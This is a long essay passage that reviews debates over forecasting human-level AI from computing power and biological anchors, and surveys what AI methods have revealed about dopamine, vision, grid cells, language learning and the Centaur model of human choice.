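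*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

where *C* is the available computing power, *K* is knowledge and *R* is the computing power required at that level of knowledge. Forecasters have good records of *C*. They have no good way to measure *K* and know almost nothing about *R*. Biology supplies at most one value of *R*, the amount that evolution needed, and evolution works nothing like an engineer.

Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron, for example, can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. He thinks comparing their computing power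 seems reasonable only because people don't know how either one would use it to think.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power use if AI had improved systematically as it used more power, if programs had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions. This is a good answer to the charge that computation is an arbitrary measure. It gives less support to the anchors, because AI can improve steadily with computation without reaching human level at the amount estimated for the brain.

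Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's approach against the past. He argued that if better methods halve the required computation every two to three years, as she assumed, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the methods of 2017 and twice the computation. They should also have been able to play professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He believed neither claim. In 2006, researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The leading 2007 entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into one much better model.

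Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring AI sooner than Cotra thought. Evolution produced human intelligence without using any knowledge of how to design a mind, and one estimate is that this took 10<sup>43</sup> operations. He estimates that training by gradient descent has already cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and researchers looking for more efficient methods should cut it further. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character objects that if Cotra's method might not work with any amount of computing power, her date is not an upper limit, so he can't call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He replies that biological anchors provide almost no information about the date, and that he has other reasons for thinking her date is too late.

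### What Cotra's defenders replied

Karnofsky mainly replied that Cotra never assumed developers would use the methods of 2020. She estimated when they could afford one expensive route, so her date is a soft upper limit. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky gave this as the main reason for taking the method seriously. Cotra expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when safety testing or a shortage of data might hold developers back. She also thought it would be too pessimistic about the 2070s, because developers would probably have found another route by then.

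The limit holds only if the computation-heavy route would eventually work. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's exact design, if scaled up, would level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further improvements.

Later events have not fully settled this. In 2026 Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten that no new paradigm had overturned Cotra's approach and that progress had been mostly smooth and measurable. He saw one relevant break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he thought it too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, credits this change with speeding up AI progress and estimates that GPT-5 is at most about ten times bigger than GPT-4.

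Nobody has run Yudkowsky's exact experiment, because developers kept changing the design. They added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and many adopted "mixture of experts", in which only part of a network processes each input. Yudkowsky had used mixture of experts to show how even a small new idea might upset Cotra's calculation, although he doubted that the technique would succeed. He was right that AI would move faster than she expected. But, as Karnofsky had thought likely, most of the new ideas improved neural networks instead of replacing them.

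### What Moravec had predicted

The dialogue is persuasive largely because of the failed forecast at its start. Yudkowsky has Moravec predict, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that human-level AI will arrive in about 2010. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, almost exactly as he predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. Yudkowsky gives the same verdict on each later attempt to forecast AI from biology.

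Readers of the dialogue disputed this account. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec predicted that $10 million supercomputers would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Another commenter found the words "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. Yudkowsky had suggested that Moravec might have changed his argument by 1998, but both passages come from the 1988 book.

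The critics are more convincing, because 2010 was Moravec's date for the first adequate supercomputer, and his date for human-level machines has not yet arrived. Karnofsky went further, saying that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive for 1988, when most people thought human-level AI was far off. Moravec's reasoning is still flawed, since it left out the computation needed for training. But without his forecast as the clearest example of the method's failure, the dialogue has to rely on the argument about *K* and *R*.

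### Does the model just restate Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing power keeps growing exponentially for long enough, developers will eventually have enough to run almost any computation, including an imitation of evolution. When he assumed that computers would stop improving, the model's chance of transformative AI this century fell from about 78% to 34%.

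A large fall isn't surprising, since Cotra spread her probability over some twenty orders of magnitude of computation and cheaper computers accounted for about six of them. Alexander replied that a model can be informative despite its background assumptions, and that hers also assumes no meteor will hit the Earth. But a slowdown in computing is far more likely than a meteor strike. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* finds it too optimistic to expect the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years for half a century.

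The charge is strongest against Cotra's later dates. Once spending in her model reaches its limit, only cheaper computing, better methods and economic growth can increase the size of a training run. Human-level AI in the 2030s would therefore depend much less on Moore's law than human-level AI in the 2080s. Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research, and that forecast was her largest error.

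### The claim that no amount of computing is enough

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a person in a natural and social environment is a complex system whose behaviour mathematics can capture only partially and for limited purposes. If nobody can construct an adequate model, more computing will not help. Their objection differs from van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which concerns how long learning would take.

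The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins as often as she loses shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 130 times the original stake because a few players have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about half a percent of her stake left.

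A learning system's past results guarantee its future performance only if new cases come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps changing this distribution, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

One objection rests on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer should be able to do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

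They are right that nobody will build AI by measuring every particle in a brain. But with this answer they concede that a brain may be computable, which changes their argument from a mathematical impossibility to a claim about what people can find out. Their point about prediction is also irrelevant, because people can't predict an open environment either, and a simulated brain that coped with it as well as people do would be intelligent.

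Peters's gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Someone who watches a few dozen rounds can work out the rules and decline to play. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack such recurring patterns. If so, their argument depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and human language and behaviour contain a great many patterns. Brains must also learn from a limited past. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond adequately to new situations "without any preparation", and they insist that the mind is entirely physical, but they don't explain why no machine could ever do the same.

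Their argument also predicts that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training data, but almost every long sentence is new, and models usually handle new sentences well. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the proofs can't have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has exact rules and everyday life doesn't. But they had earlier argued that AI could not emulate dialogue because the context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting, and chatbots now hold long conversations on unplanned subjects. Even in programming, where they complain of high error rates, they call language models "very effective and efficient" when people carefully review the output.

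They have a better case against some of the evidence for AI's abilities. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and the best systems scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some published solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit such leaks, leading models at first scored only about 23%.

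These findings make the old scores hard to interpret, but some of the flawed tests made models look worse than they were by rejecting programs that worked. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't prove an ability is missing, and that models have improved on tests that resist leaks. Their case against human-level AI therefore has to rest on the mathematics, which doesn't establish it.

### Sutton on computing and ideas

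In an interview published by IBM in 2025, Sutton also said that more computing power helps but is not the core ingredient of intelligence. He expects human-level AI to come from a better learning system, not a larger model, and he thinks the field still needs breakthroughs in learning from experience.

This is consistent with his bitter lesson, in which cheaper computing favours general methods but somebody still has to invent them. He also gave a 25% chance of human-level AI within five years, by 2030, and a 50% chance within fifteen, by 2040. His slides from ten years earlier had the same dates. His forecast therefore depends on people finding the right methods in time, and his chart of computing prices can't show that they will.

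### Measuring new ideas

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs for the same result. In the 2020 study Cotra relied on, Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition networks until each was as accurate as AlexNet and counted the operations, which gave their factor of 44 over seven years. They also described a similar trend in older software for optimization problems such as scheduling, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

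For language models, the best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model that related prediction error to the size of each network, the amount of training text and the year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, close to the figure of 3 that exposed Cotra's mistake.

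Studies that use scores on practical tests find faster gains, such as MIRI's 16 to 60 times a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks 3 times a year is too low for how fast the computing power needed to match an earlier model falls, and suggests something more like 10 to 30. An estimate based on predicting text leaves out both distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, and improvements made after the initial training. But developers can distil only from a model that already exists, so the higher figures probably overstate how fast ideas advance the most capable models.

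All these estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations described in the literature multiplied that by less than 10. They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with older LSTM networks at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, which allowed them to account for a gain of about 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

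The scaling law *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup> shows how an advantage can grow in this way. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well with computation *C*<sub>0</sub>, but the new one has a larger exponent *b*. With more computation *C*, the new method is worth

gain = (*C* / *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*b*<sub>new</sub>/*b*<sub>old</sub> − 1</sup>

This gain is how many times more computation the old method would need for the same result. If the new exponent is 25% larger, the gain is 1 at *C*<sub>0</sub>, 10 at ten thousand times *C*<sub>0</sub> and 100 at a hundred million times *C*<sub>0</sub>. The idea would seem useless on a small computer. At a hundred million times *C*<sub>0</sub>, the gain would equal about 17 years of falling chip prices at the rate Cotra assumed, but nobody could get it without a computer that large.

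In such a case, the effects of ideas and hardware multiply, so the hundredfold gain can't be divided into a share for each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

Computer chess gives a similar result. In *Biological Anchors*, Christiano uses measurements by a researcher named Hippke to compare a modern program with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He reports that the modern program could have won in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computation Fritz used, while hardware had since improved by far more than 1,000 times. By this measure hardware mattered more, but software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, which the old software could hardly do on any computer.

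Mark Xu, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, explained such results by suggesting that each method keeps improving with more computation only within a certain range. Beyond that range, extra computation helps little, and a new method is useful mainly because it extends the range. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts that old methods with somewhat more computing could reproduce recent AI. It also explains why transformers became so valuable when they did.

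More computing also helps produce new ideas. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that it lets researchers run more experiments and leads them to look for methods that can use it. He therefore attributed most past progress to hardware. Charlie Steiner objected that software advances might still be much less predictable than hardware advances, and a few decades of records aren't enough to rule this out.

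This matters for any forecast that multiplies the two rates. By Crox's figures, computation grows about 3.6-fold a year and methods improve about 3-fold. If computation stopped growing, multiplying the rates would still give 3-fold progress a year. But researchers would have fewer new experiments to run, and ideas that help only at larger scales would stop helping, so the rate would probably fall below 3-fold.

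## What AI has taught about human and animal minds

Sutton wants a single science of mind that covers machines and animals. Researchers have compared AI methods with brains since the 1990s, so we can already check his first claim against their results. The oldest comparison, between temporal-difference learning and dopamine, supports his claim best.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that some neurons deep in the brain release. Rats will press a bar to stimulate these neurons, often in preference to food, which suggests that the neurons are involved in reward. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that the neurons' response to a reward depends on whether the animal expects it. They reviewed recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. Early in training, most of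 the dopamine neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due.

Schultz and colleagues recognized this pattern from temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. The method corrects its predictions using the error

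*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t* and *V*(*t*) is the total future reward that the learner predicts at that time. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse.

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and *γ* is 1. The light comes on without warning, so the prediction just before it is always 0. The light's value also starts at 0, and after each trial the learner raises it by half of the error at the juice.

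| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, as the monkeys' dopamine response did. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the dip. Schultz and colleagues used a more detailed version with a separate prediction for each moment after the light, so their model could also learn when the juice was due.

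Sutton and Barto drew heavily on psychologists' data about how animals learn to predict when they developed the method. For example, if a rat has learned that a light means food and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. This history fits Sutton's hope for a shared science better than it fits the idea that engineers will explain minds on their own.

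A later improvement to the method by AI researchers also seems to fit brains. Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates the average reward, but around 2017 researchers at DeepMind built programs that learned the whole range of possible rewards, and these programs played video games better. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard proposed that dopamine neurons do something similar. The team based its proposal on the fact that some of these neurons respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones.

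Suppose a cue leads to either nothing or 10 drops of juice, with equal chances. A neuron that weighs good and bad surprises equally will settle on a prediction of 5 drops. One that weighs good surprises three times as heavily will settle on 7.5, because a good surprise of 2.5 drops, counted three times, balances a bad surprise of 7.5. One that weighs bad surprises three times as heavily will settle on 2.5. Together, such neurons carry information about the spread of possible rewards as well as the average.

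In recordings from mice, the same medium-sized reward raised the firing of some dopamine neurons and lowered that of others. Neurons that needed a larger reward before their firing rose also responded more strongly to better-than-expected rewards. The researchers could not reproduce this pattern by adding random noise to the older theory. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later described the same relationship in single neurons of the primate cortex, though the distributional theory explained only part of the variation among those neurons.

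### A rival account of dopamine

Later evidence challenged the prediction-error theory. In 2019, researchers found that dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze responded to sights and movements as well as to reward. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* reports that the result surprised Nathaniel Daw of Princeton, who had expected the theory to explain the data easily. He and his colleagues now propose that each neuron computes a prediction error from its own narrow selection of inputs.

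*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different theory, in which animals learn by looking back. When a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for what came before it. If a tone precedes rewards more often than it would by chance, the animal treats the tone as a cause. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The two theories make similar predictions about the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differed, and measured dopamine release in mice.

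In one test, thirsty mice received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. Under the prediction-error theory, the dopamine response should start high and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting, but it grew in every mouse. In another test, the mice had learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, and the experimenters lengthened the delay to nine seconds. A more distant reward should count for less, so the dopamine response to the tone should have fallen. The mice adjusted the timing of their licking, but the response hardly changed. The looking-back theory did better in all eleven tests.

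Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group could explain most of these results with other versions of the prediction-error theory. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the 2022 work, accepted the point but objected that animals cannot use a different algorithm for each paper.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues reported evidence against Namboodiri's theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They gave mice extra rewards beyond those that followed a familiar cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice's dopamine response to the familiar cue declined, and they licked less after it. When a second cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. If the mice learned only by looking back from rewards, both cases should have had the same effect, because in both the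 familiar cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards. The prediction-error theory can explain the difference, because unannounced rewards raise what the mouse expects between cues, so the familiar cue improves less on that expectation. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls this conclusion premature, because the mice may have treated the two cues as one kind of signal.

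Namboodiri's group has since found that mice learn more from each trial roughly in proportion to the time between rewards, which the standard theory did not anticipate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught two groups of mice that a tone meant sugar. The group with about a minute between trials needed 94 trials to learn. The group with ten minutes between trials needed fewer than nine, so both took about the same total time. Most versions of temporal-difference learning let the modeller choose how much the animal learns from each trial, so they can match either group, but they do not explain why that amount should increase tenfold when the wait is ten times as long.

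The brain's circuitry supports the older theory. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate neurons in the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals and sends signals back. When they stimulated these neurons at a steady rate, the dopamine neurons' firing rose briefly at the start and dipped at the end. When they slowly increased the stimulation and then cut it off, the dip was larger than the rise. The dopamine neurons were responding approximately to changes in their input, as the formula requires, even in mice that had learned nothing in the laboratory. A filter with a fast positive part and a slower negative part predicted 81% of the variation in dopamine release. The ratio of the two parts gave a discount factor of 0.53 per second. Another group had inferred a similar value, 0.56, from a task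 with delayed rewards, but a third had found about 0.9.

Namboodiri told the reporter Natalia Mesa that this does not "totally rule out" his theory, which also subtracts an earlier value from the present one (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences, or even on dopamine.

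The prediction-error theory will probably survive in a revised form, perhaps as an account of only some dopamine neurons. Sutton's claim does not depend heavily on the outcome, because both theories are learning algorithms that researchers can simulate and test against each other. AI gave neuroscientists a theory precise enough for experiments to disprove, and before the 1980s nobody had an algorithm that dealt with delayed rewards in this detail.

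### Networks that recognize objects

The visual system of a monkey or a person processes images in stages. Neurons in the early stages respond to simple features, such as edges at a particular angle. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, near the end, respond to complicated shapes, and for a long time nobody could say which features of those shapes they responded to.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT found a way to predict these neurons' responses without naming the features. They trained artificial networks to recognize objects, then showed the same images to the networks and to monkeys. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to its responses to some of the images, then tested whether the same sum predicted its responses to the rest. Their best network, which was trained without any brain recordings, explained about half of the variation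 that any model could have explained. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Nancy Kanwisher of MIT called the similarity astonishing, given that one system is a computer program and the other is "a bunch of biological goo".

Networks have also helped to explain why the visual system has the parts it does. Brain scans show that some areas respond mainly to faces, but they don't show whether people are born with these areas or develop them by seeing faces. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained one network to identify 450 kinds of object and to name 1,700 celebrities. When they disabled parts of it, they found that some units mattered only for faces and others only for objects, although nobody had programmed the network to separate the two tasks. To their surprise, a network that learned to classify food separated that task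 too. Other researchers later found areas of the human brain that specialize in food.

This shows that experience can be enough to produce specialized areas, but not that human face areas arise this way. Evidence from animals makes it more likely that they do. In 2017 Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas.

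Vision networks have helped settle an argument about memory. Researchers disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to pick the odd one out in a set of pictures. Some had found that damage there impaired people on "complex" pictures, while others had found no effect. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes how Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through a vision network. People needed the region only for pictures where the network could not find the odd one out. Researchers had called both kinds of pictures "complex", and the network gave them a way to measure the difference.

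### Do better networks make better brain models?

In the 2014 results, networks that recognized objects more accurately also tended to predict neurons' responses better. This suggested that engineers would advance neuroscience just by making networks better at recognizing objects.

The correlation has since weakened. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks that differed in size, design and amount of training. Larger networks kept getting closer to human behaviour in recognizing objects, but their ability to predict neural responses levelled off. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported three sets of comparisons with people and monkeys. The match between networks and primates stopped improving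 as the networks reached human accuracy, and sometimes got worse. They suspect that the most accurate networks use visual strategies that primates do not.

Josephine Raugel and colleagues at Meta reached a more hopeful result the same year. They trained versions of an image network called DINOv3 and compared them with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. The largest version, trained longest on photographs of scenes like those people see, matched the recordings best. Both studies could be right, because scans of human brains average over very large numbers of neurons, so a mismatch in single neurons could easily go unnoticed. Meta's team also compared members of one family of networks, while Linsley and colleagues compared many unrelated designs.

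A network with a high score can also recognize objects differently from people. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant in one picture. People called it a cat, but standard networks usually called such pictures elephants. Texture is a shortcut of the kind Mitchell described, and a network that relies on it can still do well on ordinary tests and predict the responses of many neurons.

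Object recognition therefore partly supports Sutton's first claim. Training networks for a useful task gave neuroscientists their best models of the later visual areas. But they can no longer assume that they will learn more about animal vision from a more capable vision system.

### Grid cells

When a rat wanders around a box, some neurons near its hippocampus fire whenever it crosses any of a set of evenly spaced points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. May-Britt and Edvard Moser, whose laboratory discovered these grid cells in 2005, shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Neuroscientists think the cells help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements.

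In 2018 a DeepMind team trained a network to track its position from simulated speeds and turns, and patterns like those of grid cells appeared inside it. Other groups got similar results. It seemed that any good learner would develop grids if it had to track its position, which would have explained why animals have them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this idea in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. About 90% learned to track position, but only around a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells, even by a generous standard. The result depended mainly on what the networks were trained to output. Those trained to output position as plain coordinates developed no grid cells. Grid cells did appear in networks trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells,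 which fire at a single location, but only if each place cell's response had a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition. The width the modellers chose for this response also set the spacing of the grid. The networks generally developed only one group of grid cells, whereas animals have several with different spacings.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had produced some of the earlier grids, replied that their mathematical theory had already identified which choices would lead to grids. In their view, many of the 11,000 networks failed because they used settings that the theory predicted would fail. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means that tracking position is not enough to produce grids. Schaeffer and Fiete's group later trained networks with goals taken from the mathematics of efficient codes, and obtained grids with several spacings at once. In both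 cases, people found the explanation by working out on paper what a grid is good for, and used the networks to check it.

### Language models and brain scans

Neuroscientists have even less to start from when they study language, because no other animal has it. In 2021 Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues applied the method from vision research to 43 language models. The best models predicted nearly all the variation, apart from noise, in brain recordings of people reading or listening to sentences. GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, did especially well. Because GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word, the researchers suggested that the brain's language areas may also work by prediction.

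Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues later found simpler explanations for much of this success in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Brain scans change slowly, so two sentences read one after the other produce similar scans. Many studies had randomly divided sentences between the set for fitting the model and the set for testing it, so neighbouring sentences often ended up in different sets. When sentences were divided this way, a dummy predictor that knew only which sentences were close together in time did better than the language models. When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbours in the same set, using the study's main set of scans, the length of a sentence, its position in the passage and the ordinary meanings of its words accounted for most of what GPT-2 could predict. Only a small part was left for grammar and the way context alters meaning.

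Fedorenko's group has also found limits to how well models match people. Her doctoral student Eghbal Hosseini looked for sentences that different models represent differently, and none of the models matched human responses to those sentences, The Transmitter reports. The models did match human responses to sentences that they represented similarly.

Bigger models have not helped much here either. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas rose while they were learning the rules of language, then levelled off even as they kept gaining knowledge and reasoning ability. This makes sense if, as Kanwisher says, language and thought are separate in the brain. It also means that we can learn little from the match about how people think.

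### Does grammar have to be innate?

Language models can contribute more to the older question of whether children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Chomsky and many other linguists argue that they must be, because they hear too little to work out the grammar of their language. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, for example, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only simple sentences might guess that the rule is to move the first "is", and would then say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children do not seem to make this mistake, even though nobody explains the rule to them.

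Language models have learned something about grammatical structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", they favour "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe models that learned agreement only from sentences in which the subject and verb were adjacent, and still got it right when many words separated them. These results count against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from data at all. But Millière and Buckner point out that whether children could do so is a separate question, because large models read vastly more than a child hears.

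Researchers have therefore trained models on about as many words as a child might hear. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants may use at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of ten. On the organizers' tests, the best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. However, winning entries were trained on the same text repeatedly. In 2025 the organizers limited the number of passes through the text, which makes the comparison with children fairer.

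Small models also allow experiments that nobody could do on a child. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) chose a rare English construction, "a beautiful five days", which uses "a" even though the noun is plural. They deleted every example from a 100-million-word training text and trained a model on the rest. The model still scored the construction as more acceptable than scrambled versions of it, but did so less well when they also removed related phrases such as "a few days". A learner can therefore pick up a rare pattern from more common, related ones, without hearing it or being born knowing it.

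Models have done less well on the question about the smiling boy. Aditya Yedetore, Tal Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcripts of what adults say to young children. The questions the networks produced fitted the wrong rule, which is based on word order, better than the right one.

Together these studies weaken the case for innate grammar without refuting it. They show that general learners can learn much more grammar from 100 million words than linguists once thought possible, but children know most of their grammar by about five, when they have heard perhaps half as many. Children also see what people are talking about, which could make grammar easier to learn than it is from text alone. If a model trained on a five-year-old's experience learned the right rule for questions, that would remove one of the main reasons to think the rule is innate.

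### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict human behaviour across psychology as a whole. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a collection of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text and trained an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on it to predict what the person would choose next. They called the trained model Centaur.

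Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialists' models did in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. It also still predicted people's choices after some changes to the experiments, such as when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a game where people choose between two spaceships to search for treasure on other planets. Its internal activity also became a better predictor of brain scans, although nobody had trained it on scans. Binz and colleagues presented it as a candidate for a unified model of cognition.

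Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reject that description. They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on people's choices. Some of these models fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and models without Centaur's training could match brain scans about as well too. The researchers conclude that neither kind of match is evidence that Centaur works as a mind does, because training a model to reproduce choices rewards it for agreeing with people, however it does so.

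Two other critics, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu, removed the task instructions from Centaur's input, and it still predicted people's choices surprisingly well. A person needs to know the task to do it sensibly, but a model can often predict that person's choices by continuing the pattern in their earlier ones. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues also found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test in which people typically manage about seven.

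Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the predictor can see what the person has done so far. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate its own choices from start to finish. Its choices differed systematically from people's, so psychologists cannot yet use it to try out an experiment before recruiting volunteers.

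Centaur is still an impressive predictor, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. But it is much weaker as an account of the mind than the label "unified model" implies, because a theory of memory has to explain why people forget the eighth digit in a list.

### From predictors to theories

Centaur covers far more behaviour than temporal-difference learning, but the temporal-difference error formula specifies what dopamine neurons compute and why a learner would need it. Anyone can therefore work out in advance what should happen if the sugar comes at random or the delay grows longer. Jeong and colleagues could attack the theory because it made predictions like these. Researchers can find out what Centaur predicts only by running it, and a wrong prediction does not show them which assumption to give up.

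Of the five cases, AI supplied a theory in this sense only for dopamine. Vision networks and brain-matched language models are mainly predictors. The networks that learned about faces and rare constructions directly tested what a learner could get from experience, and arguments about what is innate depend partly on that. The theory of grid cells came mostly from mathematics that people did separately.

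This pattern is more encouraging for Sutton's research programme than for the industry around it. His formula fits on one line, and researchers needed very little computing power to test it against the recordings. Enormous growth in computing power has since produced much better machines, but the best vision and language systems have not become correspondingly better models of the brain.

A predictor can still help researchers find a theory. Carvalho and Lampinen want cognitive scientists to build their models from theories, but allow that systems trained to reproduce experimental data may be useful for designing experiments. Binz and colleagues went further, using Centaur to find a rule for how people in an experiment chose between two products based on experts' ratings. They first prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy. According to its description,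 people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, and noticed that people sometimes follow the best expert against the majority. A rule that blended the two strategies predicted the choices as well as Centaur did and was easy to understand.

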